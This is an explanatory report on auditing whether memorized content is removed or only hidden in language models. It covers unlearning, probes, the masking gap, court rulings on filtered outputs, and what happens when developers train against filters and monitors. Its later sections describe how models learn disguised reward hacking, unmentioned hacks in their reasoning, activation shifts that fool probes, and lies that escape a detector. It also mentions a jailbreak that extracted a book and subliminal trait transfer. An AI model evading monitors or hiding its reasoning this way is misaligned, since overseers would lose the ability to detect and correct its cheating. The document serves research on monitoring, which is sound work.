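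Liu and colleagues also varied the training data to find out why the recovery worked. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought back about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami. Training on the same kind of task with 5,736 computer-generated stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages, so learning to expand summaries is not enough by itself. They suggest that the novels work because the models had already seen them, and that training on familiar text reactivates other memorized text. That explanation fits the results, but the comparison covers only one test book.

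This test can easily miss memorized text. In the experiment with generated stories, an auditor who had used only those stories would have recovered very little of *The Handmaid's Tale* from models that had memorized much of it. A failed recovery is evidence of removal only if the same procedure succeeds on text the model is known to contain.

A book published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, like those Cooper and colleagues used, would have been a useful control. The comparisons with unrelated books only partly make up for its absence.

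### Recovery after unlearning

Developers also train models specifically to forget knowledge, but this is often reversible. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) note in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that studies have repeatedly recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge through further training or by examining activations.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks the possible outcomes of unlearning by how hard they are to reverse. A model may only stop producing the material in answer to ordinary questions, and unusual prompts may still elicit it. Unlearning may instead weaken the stored knowledge so that only part of it is recoverable. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the material, and even someone with the weights can't recover it. The survey describes true forgetting as an open challenge for large language models.

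*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard for erasure. It counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. RMU and a second unlearning method, NPO, count as erasure under this definition. The paper also describes a method for reading answers from the model's internal state. This method found answers that a model was concealing, but after unlearning it did no better than on facts the model didn't know. The paper says light further training can still restore some of this knowledge, so a fact may seem erased on both the prompt test and the internal one and yet be recoverable.

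Models with the same visible behavior can also differ internally. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compares unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-7B, including gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers. Both reduced the overlap between the model's replies and the unwanted text to almost zero. On three topics, a membership-inference attack scored between 0.92 and 0.99 before unlearning, about 1.00 after DPO, and between 0.10 and 0.70 after gradient ascent. An auditor who read only the replies would have judged the two methods about equally successful. The lower scores after gradient ascent don't prove that it removed the knowledge, because it can damage a model's predictions in general.

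Facts are harder to test than books, because a model can guess or infer them. An auditor could give the model further training on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half, chosen so that nobody could work them out from the first. The auditor would also need to give the same training to a comparison model that never saw any of the facts. Suppose the suspect model's accuracy rises from 26% to 61% and the comparison model's from 25% to 33%. The difference in their gains is

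$$(61-26)-(33-25)=27$$

percentage points, and this is the part that points to hidden knowledge. The other 8 points could come from practice with the format of the questions.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input, like the detector of harmful prompts that Khatri and colleagues trained. To build one, researchers run the model on labeled examples and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then adjust the probe's own weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself doesn't change. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

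$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b,$$

where $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the activations and the training process chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the labels are "recited" and "original", a high score $s$ might mean that the model is reciting.

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can memorize its training examples. Researchers therefore test it on new examples and often train a second probe on shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between examples and labels, so the second probe's score shows how well a probe can do without any useful information from the model.

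In *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, Patel and Wang (2024) trained probes to recognize when a model is reciting memorized training text. In a wide range of tests on unfamiliar material, the probes outperformed classifiers that read only the text, and they needed fewer examples and fewer parameters. Patel and Wang also used the probes as a filter that discards a flagged passage and has the model generate a new one.

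This kind of probe still works when a filter screens the model's finished text, but it detects recitation only while the model is reciting. It detects nothing if the model has learned to refuse or if nobody has found a prompt that starts the recitation.

Testing whether a model still has particular knowledge requires a different probe, one that predicts the correct answer to a question from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. Suppose one activation is 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and the model's last layer gives that activation a weight of zero. The activation then has no effect on the model's answers, which may be no better than guesses. A probe can give the same activation a weight of one and be right every time. Vanagas and colleagues prove more generally that a model's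 answers can be at chance level while a probe reads the correct ones almost as well as before.

If a probe finds information in a model's activations that the model's answers don't show, the information is hidden rather than removed, and someone who can change the weights may be able to reconnect it to the model's output. But a successful probe doesn't show that ordinary prompts could bring the information out. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answers change.

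### The masking gap

Vanagas and colleagues turn the comparison between a model and a probe into a number, the masking gap. In general terms, it is how much more accurate the best available probe is than the model's own answers. For their experiments, they calculated how much further the model's accuracy fell than the probe's:

$$\mu_{\text{rel}} = (b_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{after}}) - (p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}).$$

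Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly and a probe gets 68%. If a filter scrambles the answers, the model's accuracy falls to 25% and the probe's stays at 68%, so the model's accuracy drops 45 points more than the probe's. If the developer removes the knowledge and both fall to 25%, the model's accuracy drops only 2 points more than the probe's.

To let one model give different users different abilities, Vanagas and colleagues modified Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, so that software can weaken any of 84 of its components for a particular user. They then searched for settings that lowered its WMDP scores without doing much harm elsewhere. The search gave no extra reward for lowering accuracy below 25%, the chance level, because a model has to identify the correct answer to avoid it more often than chance. A score well below 25% would therefore be a sign of masking.

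The researchers split the questions in half before starting. They used one half to search for settings and train the probes, and looked at the other only once, at the end. For comparison, they built a pure filter that scrambled the model's scores for the four answer letters after the model had finished computing. The table gives each masking gap as a percentage of this filter's gap.

| Subject | Fall in accuracy, search half | Fall in accuracy, held-out half | Masking gap, search half | Masking gap, held-out half |
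|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 11% | 13% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 53% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 15% | −5% |

In chemistry, results from the half of the questions used in the search would have been misleading. On those questions, the setting appeared to work about half by removal and half by masking. On new questions, most of its effect and most of the apparent masking disappeared. A search through many settings favors those that happen to do well on the questions used to choose them.

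Vanagas and colleagues conclude from the held-out results that the settings remove knowledge more than they mask it, as far as this kind of probe can detect. The evidence is thin because the settings suppressed so little. The biology setting removed 3.8 of the 40.1 points by which the model had exceeded chance. In cybersecurity, accuracy on the held-out questions didn't fall at all, so there was nothing to classify as removal or masking. Probes at successive layers could also still detect the knowledge after every weakened component, up to the final layer, which is unsurprising if most of it remained.

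Another problem with the chemistry probe was that it got only 34.3% of the answers right on the unmodified model, while the model itself got 47.8%. It missed much of the knowledge the model had shown, so a low score after suppression would be little evidence that the knowledge was gone. Vanagas and colleagues therefore relied only on the change in the probe's accuracy, but a change measured with such a weak probe isn't very informative either.

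The researchers also looked for a way to detect masking from answers alone, which would have helped auditors who lack access to activations. They predicted that if a setting only masked knowledge, some of its effect would disappear when they combined it with another setting. On the search half, the correlation between the masking gap and the lost effect was 0.88. On the held-out half it was −0.39, which could easily be chance with only 13 settings. They had registered the prediction in advance and reported that it failed.

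### What each test can support

The tests below differ in the access they need and in how much an auditor can conclude from them. No negative result proves by itself that a problem was removed, though the comparison with a retrained model comes closest.

| Test | Access needed | If it finds the material or a difference | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the finished system | An ordinary account | The system can reveal the material, which may come from the model or from a document it fetched | The system didn't reveal it for these prompts; the model may still contain it |
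| Repeat the prompts with filters and system prompt off | The operator's cooperation, or public weights | Software or instructions around the model were hiding the material | The model doesn't produce it for these prompts; training may be suppressing it |
| Compare the probability of a known text with that of similar unseen texts | Token probabilities | The model memorized the text, or a near-copy of it | The model doesn't favor the text in this context; suppression is still possible |
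| Train further on unrelated material, then test again | A customer training service, or the weights | With suitable controls, the material was already in the weights | This training didn't recover it; the result means more if the same method recovers known material |
| Train a probe to predict the answer | Activations and labeled examples | The information is present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it | This probe couldn't read it; another probe or further training might recover it |
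| Measure the masking gap | Activations and answers from before and after the change | A large gap means that the answers got worse while the knowledge stayed readable, which points to hiding | A small gap is consistent with removal if the probe was accurate to begin with and the answers changed substantially |
| Compare with a model retrained without the material | The training data and enough computing power to retrain | The material still influences the model, if the difference is larger than between two ordinary training runs | This is the strongest support for removal, limited to the behavior that the testers compared |

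## What courts have concluded from filtered outputs

Most tests that show whether a problem was removed or only hidden need access that a rightsholder can get only from the company or through a lawsuit. Even in a lawsuit, judges may see little more than the product's outputs to people who tried to make it copy. From those outputs, they may have to decide whether the model contains a copy of a work, whether users can obtain one, or both. In 2025, two judges in California ruled mainly on what users could obtain, while a court in Munich treated the copy inside the model as a separate infringement.

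### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic for training the models behind its chatbot, Claude, on their books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the market for the work.

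Because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, Judge William Alsup had to read unclear evidence in the authors' favor, so he assumed that each model had memorized the books almost word for word and could have reproduced them. However, software between the model and the public filtered both prompts and replies, and the authors didn't allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Alsup compared this software to the limits in Google Books, which shows searchers short snippets but not enough to replace the book.

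The absence of copied output helped Anthropic on several fair use factors. Alsup reasoned that the amount used depends on how much text becomes available to the public, so copying whole books for training was "especially reasonable". On market harm, he found that training had not displaced sales in a way copyright law recognizes, since no copies or close imitations had reached users. He concluded that training on the books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not. He wrote that infringing outputs would have made this a different case, which authors remained free to bring.

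Alsup didn't measure the filter's recall, and he didn't need to, because the plaintiffs had made no claim about outputs. But his statement that the software ensured no infringing output ever reached users is stronger than an undisputed record can support. *Extracting books from production language models* describes a jailbreak that, within three months of the ruling, had recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows that a filter can satisfy a court and still let nearly all of a book through, but not that the plaintiffs' books could get past the filter or that any ordinary user received them.

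*Bartz v. Anthropic*, an analysis by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, points out that Alsup also didn't rule on the text the model produced before filtering, because the authors didn't challenge it. Neither side asked whether the filter itself used copies of books, and another court may have to answer that question.

Proof of memorization would probably not have changed the result. A perplexity test could at best have shown memorization, which Alsup already assumed. He wrote that any copies which training reasonably required inside the model served the same transformative purpose as the training. (A use is "transformative" if it adds something new instead of replacing the original.) The authors would have needed evidence that copies reached users, and a filter suppresses that evidence.

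### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had used post-training, rather than an output filter, to make its models less likely to reproduce training text, and called these measures "mitigations". Unlike a filter on Meta's servers, they also apply to downloaded copies of Llama.

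Both sides tested the models with prompts designed to make them recite. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got the model most prone to reciting to produce 50 tokens in 60% of tests, but she testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could currently use Llama to read them. For comparison, he cited the Google Books case, in which an appeals court had accepted snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book.

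A limit of 50 tokens per passage doesn't by itself show how much of a book a user could collect from many passages. Cooper and colleagues' coverage figures, calculated from Llama's probabilities, are closer to what the 16% measures. *Sandman Slim*, the book with coverage below 0.4%, is one of Kadrey's novels, so the later measurement supports Chhabria's finding for that book.

For *Harry Potter*, however, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B reached about 91%. If J. K. Rowling had been a plaintiff, the experts might have given the judge very different evidence about the same family of models. The ruling therefore doesn't show how much Llama memorized in general. Chhabria didn't claim that it did, and he stressed that it affected only the thirteen authors.

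The two sets of results aren't fully comparable. Cooper and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens of the real text before each passage, so someone would already need much of the book to extract the rest this way. They also tested models that simply continue text, while Meta's mitigations were part of post-training. Liu and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 405B that post-training can suppress memorized text without removing it. Whether the text was suppressed or absent doesn't affect Chhabria's conclusion about what users could read, but it would affect a conclusion about what the model had memorized.

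Chhabria also thought a model could harm authors without reproducing their work. A model trained on their books could flood the market with competing romances, biographies or gardening guides, and for this reason he expected that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. If other courts follow Chhabria, even a perfect filter against copying would not settle the question of market harm, because it would let the competing books through.

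### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favor (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* [Unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model], 2025). The court found one infringement in the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and another in the chatbot's replies.

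GEMA could examine only the output that the chatbot delivered, but OpenAI didn't dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. When GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, the chatbot replied with altered but clearly recognizable lyrics. The chatbot did not search the web, so it could not have copied the lyrics from a page. They were also too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the models had memorized them.

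OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the replies by testing prompts repeatedly and by setting up some versions of the chatbot as experts on song lyrics. To show how far a user can steer a reply, OpenAI submitted a prompt with thirteen riddles whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because a user who supplies a clue for every word or two contributes most of the text, while someone who asks for a song by its title contributes almost none.

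The court then had to decide whether memorization counts as copying. Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to people, directly or with the help of equipment. The court held that the models' parameters met this definition because the models could use them to generate recognizable lyrics, even though nobody could point to a separate record of each song. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores music in compressed form, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file.

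German law also has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The Munich Regional Court applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

The judgment prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, from reproducing them or making them available in the chatbot's replies. A perfect output filter could satisfy the second prohibition but not the first. The first would be hard to satisfy, judging by OpenAI's argument. The company told the court that it took many measures to prevent such outputs but could not reverse the original training, and that current research offered no way to make a model unlearn specific content. GEMA replied that OpenAI could train a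 new model on data with the duplicates removed, or buy licenses.

A good filter would have deprived GEMA of the evidence it used to prove that the models contained the lyrics. The court also mentioned perplexity and entropy as possible evidence. Entropy here measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Both measures tend to be low for memorized text. OpenAI's interface for software developers could supply some token probabilities, so this evidence was at least partly obtainable. A court that relied on these measures would still need a matched comparison, for example with newer lyrics by the same songwriters.

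OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a legal blog post on TechnoLlama, finds parts of the Regional Court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing, and suggests that the European Union's highest court might eventually have to settle the matter.

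A week earlier, London's High Court had found in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stability AI's image generator stored no copies of the pictures used to train it. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of models, so their differing findings don't necessarily conflict.

### GEMA v. Suno

The Munich court applied a similar division between model and output to music in July 2026. Its judgment against Suno, which makes song-generating software, prohibits the company from storing six works, or parts of them, in Germany as parameters of an AI model (LG München I, 2026). It also prohibits Suno from copying the works for training in the United States, and from reproducing and publicly using altered versions in its output. The works include "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

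Suno argued that it had safeguards against infringement. GEMA answered that the safeguards had not been in place when it sued, and that in any case they only stopped the system from reciting works and did nothing about memorization.

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style into Suno, but no melody or harmony. Because the prompts supplied the lyrics, only the music in the output could show memorization. They submitted the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA could choose from about 352 versions of "Atemlos". GEMA said that it had picked the clearest example and that the others infringed too.

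Picking the best example is a reasonable way to test whether the system can produce a copy, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Hundreds of attempts also make a chance resemblance in a short melody more likely. An auditor could check for this by submitting the same number of prompts for songs that Suno never trained on and comparing the closest matches.

### Preventing the harm and hiding the proof

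The case for giving a company legal credit for its filter starts from the purpose of copyright. Readers can't use a chatbot to avoid buying a book if the filter keeps them from receiving it. Legal credit also gives companies a reason to build filters that work. The US Copyright Office's May 2025 report also treats effective guardrails as a point in favor of fair use. Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025), a law firm's advice to AI developers, recommends strong output filtering because the absence of infringing output was central to Alsup's decision.

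Rightsholders can object that, under the Munich court's approach, the copy in the model is unlawful even if no one receives it, so a filter leaves the infringement in place and removes the easiest way to prove it. Even under Alsup's approach, authors can return to court if copies start to reach users, but they would first have to notice. This is difficult when a filter fails only occasionally, because the conversations in which it fails are usually private.

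Both arguments are sound because they concern different facts. A filter's success is good evidence about whether copied replies harm the market, but no evidence about what the model has memorized. Of the two California judges, Alsup assumed that the copies existed, and Chhabria drew his conclusion about what people could read. It would therefore be a mistake to cite either ruling as a finding that a model contains no copies.

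Courts could also ask for better evidence about filters. Both California judges noted that the company has to prove fair use. Alsup held gaps in the record against Anthropic, which had produced a spreadsheet about its training data and then withdrawn it. By the same reasoning, a company that relies on its filter might have to show how well the filter works on the plaintiffs' books. Its experts could run the same prompts with the filter on and in detect-only mode, or reviewers could sample the block log under a confidentiality order.

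The company might be reluctant to offer that log, because each entry for a correctly blocked passage from a plaintiff's book is evidence that the model produced a copy and that the filter kept it from reaching a user. Such an entry would probably help the company in California, under Alsup's reasoning, but in Munich it could help prove the plaintiff's case if the passage was not already in the prompt or in a document the system had fetched.

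The Munich court ordered OpenAI to disclose the number and extent of its infringing acts since the chatbot's launch in November 2022, and the revenue from them. OpenAI could estimate the number of delivered copies by searching whatever replies it has stored, but that search would miss any lyrics that a filter had blocked.

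## When the filter's verdict is used in training

If a developer uses an output filter's verdicts to train the model, the training changes the model's weights, so switching the filter off no longer brings back the original behavior. Without such training, the filter leaves the weights unchanged, even if it blocks the same copied passage a thousand times.

A developer can use the filter's verdicts in training in two ways. It can penalize the model whenever the filter flags a reply, or it can delete the flagged replies from a collection of text and train a model on the rest.

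### What a penalty rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score includes a penalty for flagged replies, training favors anything that makes flags rarer. The model may stop misbehaving or may misbehave in ways the filter misses.

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests. It can cheat by tampering with the tests, but it loses 2 points if a filter flags the cheating.

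| Behavior | Passes the tests | Filter flags it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Open cheating | 100% | 90% | −0.8 |
| Cheating disguised as ordinary code | 100% | 10% | 0.8 |

The penalty makes open cheating the worst option, but disguised cheating still scores twice as much as honest work. The model can learn to disguise its cheating without intending to hide anything, because its attempts vary at random and training makes the ones that escape the filter more common.

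If a model switches from always cheating openly to always cheating in disguise, the share of replies the filter flags falls from 90% to 10%, but the model still cheats on every task. An operator who still believed that the filter caught 90% of cheating would estimate that the model cheats on about 11% of tasks. Reading the raw output wouldn't correct the estimate unless the reader could recognize the disguise.

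Honest work would score best if the filter caught more than 30% of disguised cheating, if the penalty were larger than 6 points, or if the model could solve more than 80% of the tasks honestly.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This helps monitors because a model about to cheat will often write down its plan. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

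| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words about hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that happened without any mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often certain terms appeared, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. The 36.4% is a share of the hacks, not of all tasks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the second row suggests, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. A monitor that counted words about hacking would have shown a large improvement while hacking probably increased.

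This was one small run, and it didn't contribute to any production model. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline.

OpenAI researchers had reported a similar result in 2025, after they penalized models whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, according to the summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that such penalties can also fail to stop the cheating itself.

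### Penalties on final outputs alone

An obvious precaution is to hide the reasoning from the filter and penalize only the final output. This may not fully protect the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training a model to give better-looking answers could also change the reasoning that leads to them. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Drori and others as evidence that penalties on outputs can obscure reasoning. In Google's comparison run, however, hiding the reasoning was enough to keep mentions of hacking steady, so the effect of output penalties on reasoning probably varies in strength.

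The final output can also become harder to monitor. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests. The model wrote no reasoning, so any penalty applied only to its output. The researchers tried two monitors, a probe on the model's activations and a larger language model acting as a judge, and repeated each experiment ten times. With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

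The remaining hacks changed under the judge's penalty. The share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge slightly more likely to miss a hack. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second detector can therefore fail along with the first, even if the developer never trained against it.

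With the probe, the model first adopted a kind of hack that the probe already tended to miss. Later its activations also shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have on the original model's activations. An ordinary output filter can't interfere with a probe this way, but here a penalty that conveyed only the probe's verdict was enough to make the activations less informative.

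To find out how much of the failure came from adaptation, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time left an average score of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt:

$$3.5 - 0.9\times 3 = 0.8, \qquad 0.5 + 0.35\times 3 - 0.1\times 3 = 1.25.$$

Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned 3 more, and a flag from the monitor took away 3. The model solved about 35% of the problems honestly. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors made random mistakes, which training could not exploit, so their accuracy stayed the same whatever the hacks looked like. With a real monitor, hacking becomes the better option again once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of hacks.

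### When training against a detector works

Training on a detector's verdicts can also reduce the bad behavior itself. This has tended to work when the detector kept catching new versions of the behavior, when the training method gave the model little opportunity to search for versions the detector missed, and when training couldn't easily alter what the detector read.

Cundy and Gleave tested the first two conditions with Llama 3.1 8B. Each of their 65,000 examples contained background information, a question, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicted the background. They simulated human labelers who preferred lies unless a lie detector flagged the lie. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. The table shows the results of three training runs. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each question and learns from their scores, while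 DPO uses fixed pairs of better and worse answers that someone else has written.

| Training method | Share of lies that the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With a detector that catches a share $r$ of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth

$$2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r$$

points on average. At 57% recall that is 0.29, well below the 1 point for telling the truth, yet the second model lied almost all the time. The average was no guide to what training would produce, because GRPO could find the lies that the detector missed. Lying became unprofitable on average at a recall of one-third, but GRPO produced mostly honest models only above roughly 70% to 75%. DPO gave the model no such feedback on its own attempts, and for realistic detectors it kept the deception rate below 25%.

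A third setting that mattered was the penalty developers often add for moving too far from the original model, which was honest in this case. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed nearly the same template.

Almost all of the lies told by the second model in the table scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also raised more false alarms. An auditor who receives the detector's scores may therefore be able to spot adaptation that is not visible in its yes-or-no verdicts.

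The detector's input also matters. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer factual errors. The complete system made 58% fewer, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer initial errors. The rest came from a procedure that had the model revisit doubtful claims while answering. During training, the probes that scored the model's corrections read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its score only by changing its text, not by shifting its activations.

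*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two ways of using a probe in training. When the probe's score was part of the reward, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs. The other method adjusted the weights directly to lower the probe's score, which gives training much more precise information about the probe. Most of these runs eventually returned to hacking. By step 720, none of the monitors used this way flagged known examples of hacking at their original thresholds, even in runs where the model was still behaving well. Good behavior after this kind of training is therefore no evidence that the monitor still works. Wong and colleagues' experiments show that using the probe only through the reward isn't always safe either.

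Developers can also make honest work more rewarding, for example by using easier tasks. In Wong and colleagues' programming tasks, every unmonitored run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set. The researchers then combined easier tasks with a more capable judge and a lower flagging threshold. In a test where the model wrote short biographies and could gain points by inventing facts, the original judge had made no difference, but the improved judge eliminated the excess invention. An improved probe reduced the excess by only about 9 percentage points, partly because it detected only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during training.

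### Training on filtered outputs

If developers delete flagged replies instead of penalizing them, the model never receives a bad score to avoid, but it still trains on the failures the filter missed. If 1,000 of 10,000 replies are failures and the filter removes 900, the training set contains 9,100 replies, including 100 failures. A model that imitated this set perfectly would fail about 1.1% of the time, and the same filter would catch almost none of those failures. Wong and colleagues found a similar problem when they dropped flagged attempts from reinforcement learning. With a probe as the monitor, the model's activations no longer shifted, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

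A student model can also pick up a trait from text in which nobody can find a failure. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a "student" model on what was left. The student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another version, the teacher had learned broadly harmful behavior, and some of it passed to the student even though the filter also removed numbers with negative associations.

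The filter for number sequences is about as strict as a content filter can be. In later experiments by Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026), it deleted every reply containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A more sophisticated filter might not help much. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026) trained a classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

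Ordinary sentences can also pass on a preference. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the paraphrases that a judge considered almost perfectly faithful. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points, and by 18 when the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins instead. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

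In the original experiments, the teacher and student started from the same base model. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. Nief and colleagues suggest that a model's preferences and its choice of digits are entangled in its weights, so a student that learns to imitate the digits can also learn the preference. That would explain why transfer may depend on a shared base model, since a model with different weights may not connect the same digits with owls.

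Even with a shared base model, the effect is uneven. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, it was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary sequences, but some students chose an animal less often after training that should have made them favor it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports some transmission in all eight of its new tasks. In the summary-writing task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

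Nief and colleagues think the danger is narrower than it first appeared. They found the effect only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They couldn't check whether LoRA explains the effect in the OpenAI models that had shown it most strongly, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Some risk remains because LoRA is common.

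One of their students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favorite animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 0.9% with a different one. An auditor who tested it with only the second prompt would have missed the preference. Auditors should also examine the teacher, as Gisler and colleagues recommend, because its preference may be obvious even when the text it generates looks harmless.

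### Keeping a detector out of training

The simplest way to preserve a detector is not to train against it. Dragan and Popa present Google's accident as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI also tries to keep its models' reasoning out of the scoring, and it seems to have succeeded, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Redwood points out that OpenAI's models remain quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave.

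Such a policy can fail because of an ordinary software error. Anthropic disclosed that the scoring process had been able to read the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate mistake had already exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood credits Anthropic for reporting the errors, and doubts they are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Redwood suspects Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, so training on one affects the other.

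Redwood Research suggests that developers read 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring software receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 1%. An automated test can cover far more episodes. The developer changes the reasoning, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the score changes by more than its normal random variation. If it does, the reasoning is affecting the score.

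Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train on a detector's verdicts to keep another monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. This monitor should probably be a different kind of detector, such as a probe if the training used a judge, because in Wong and colleagues' study the judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the one that was.

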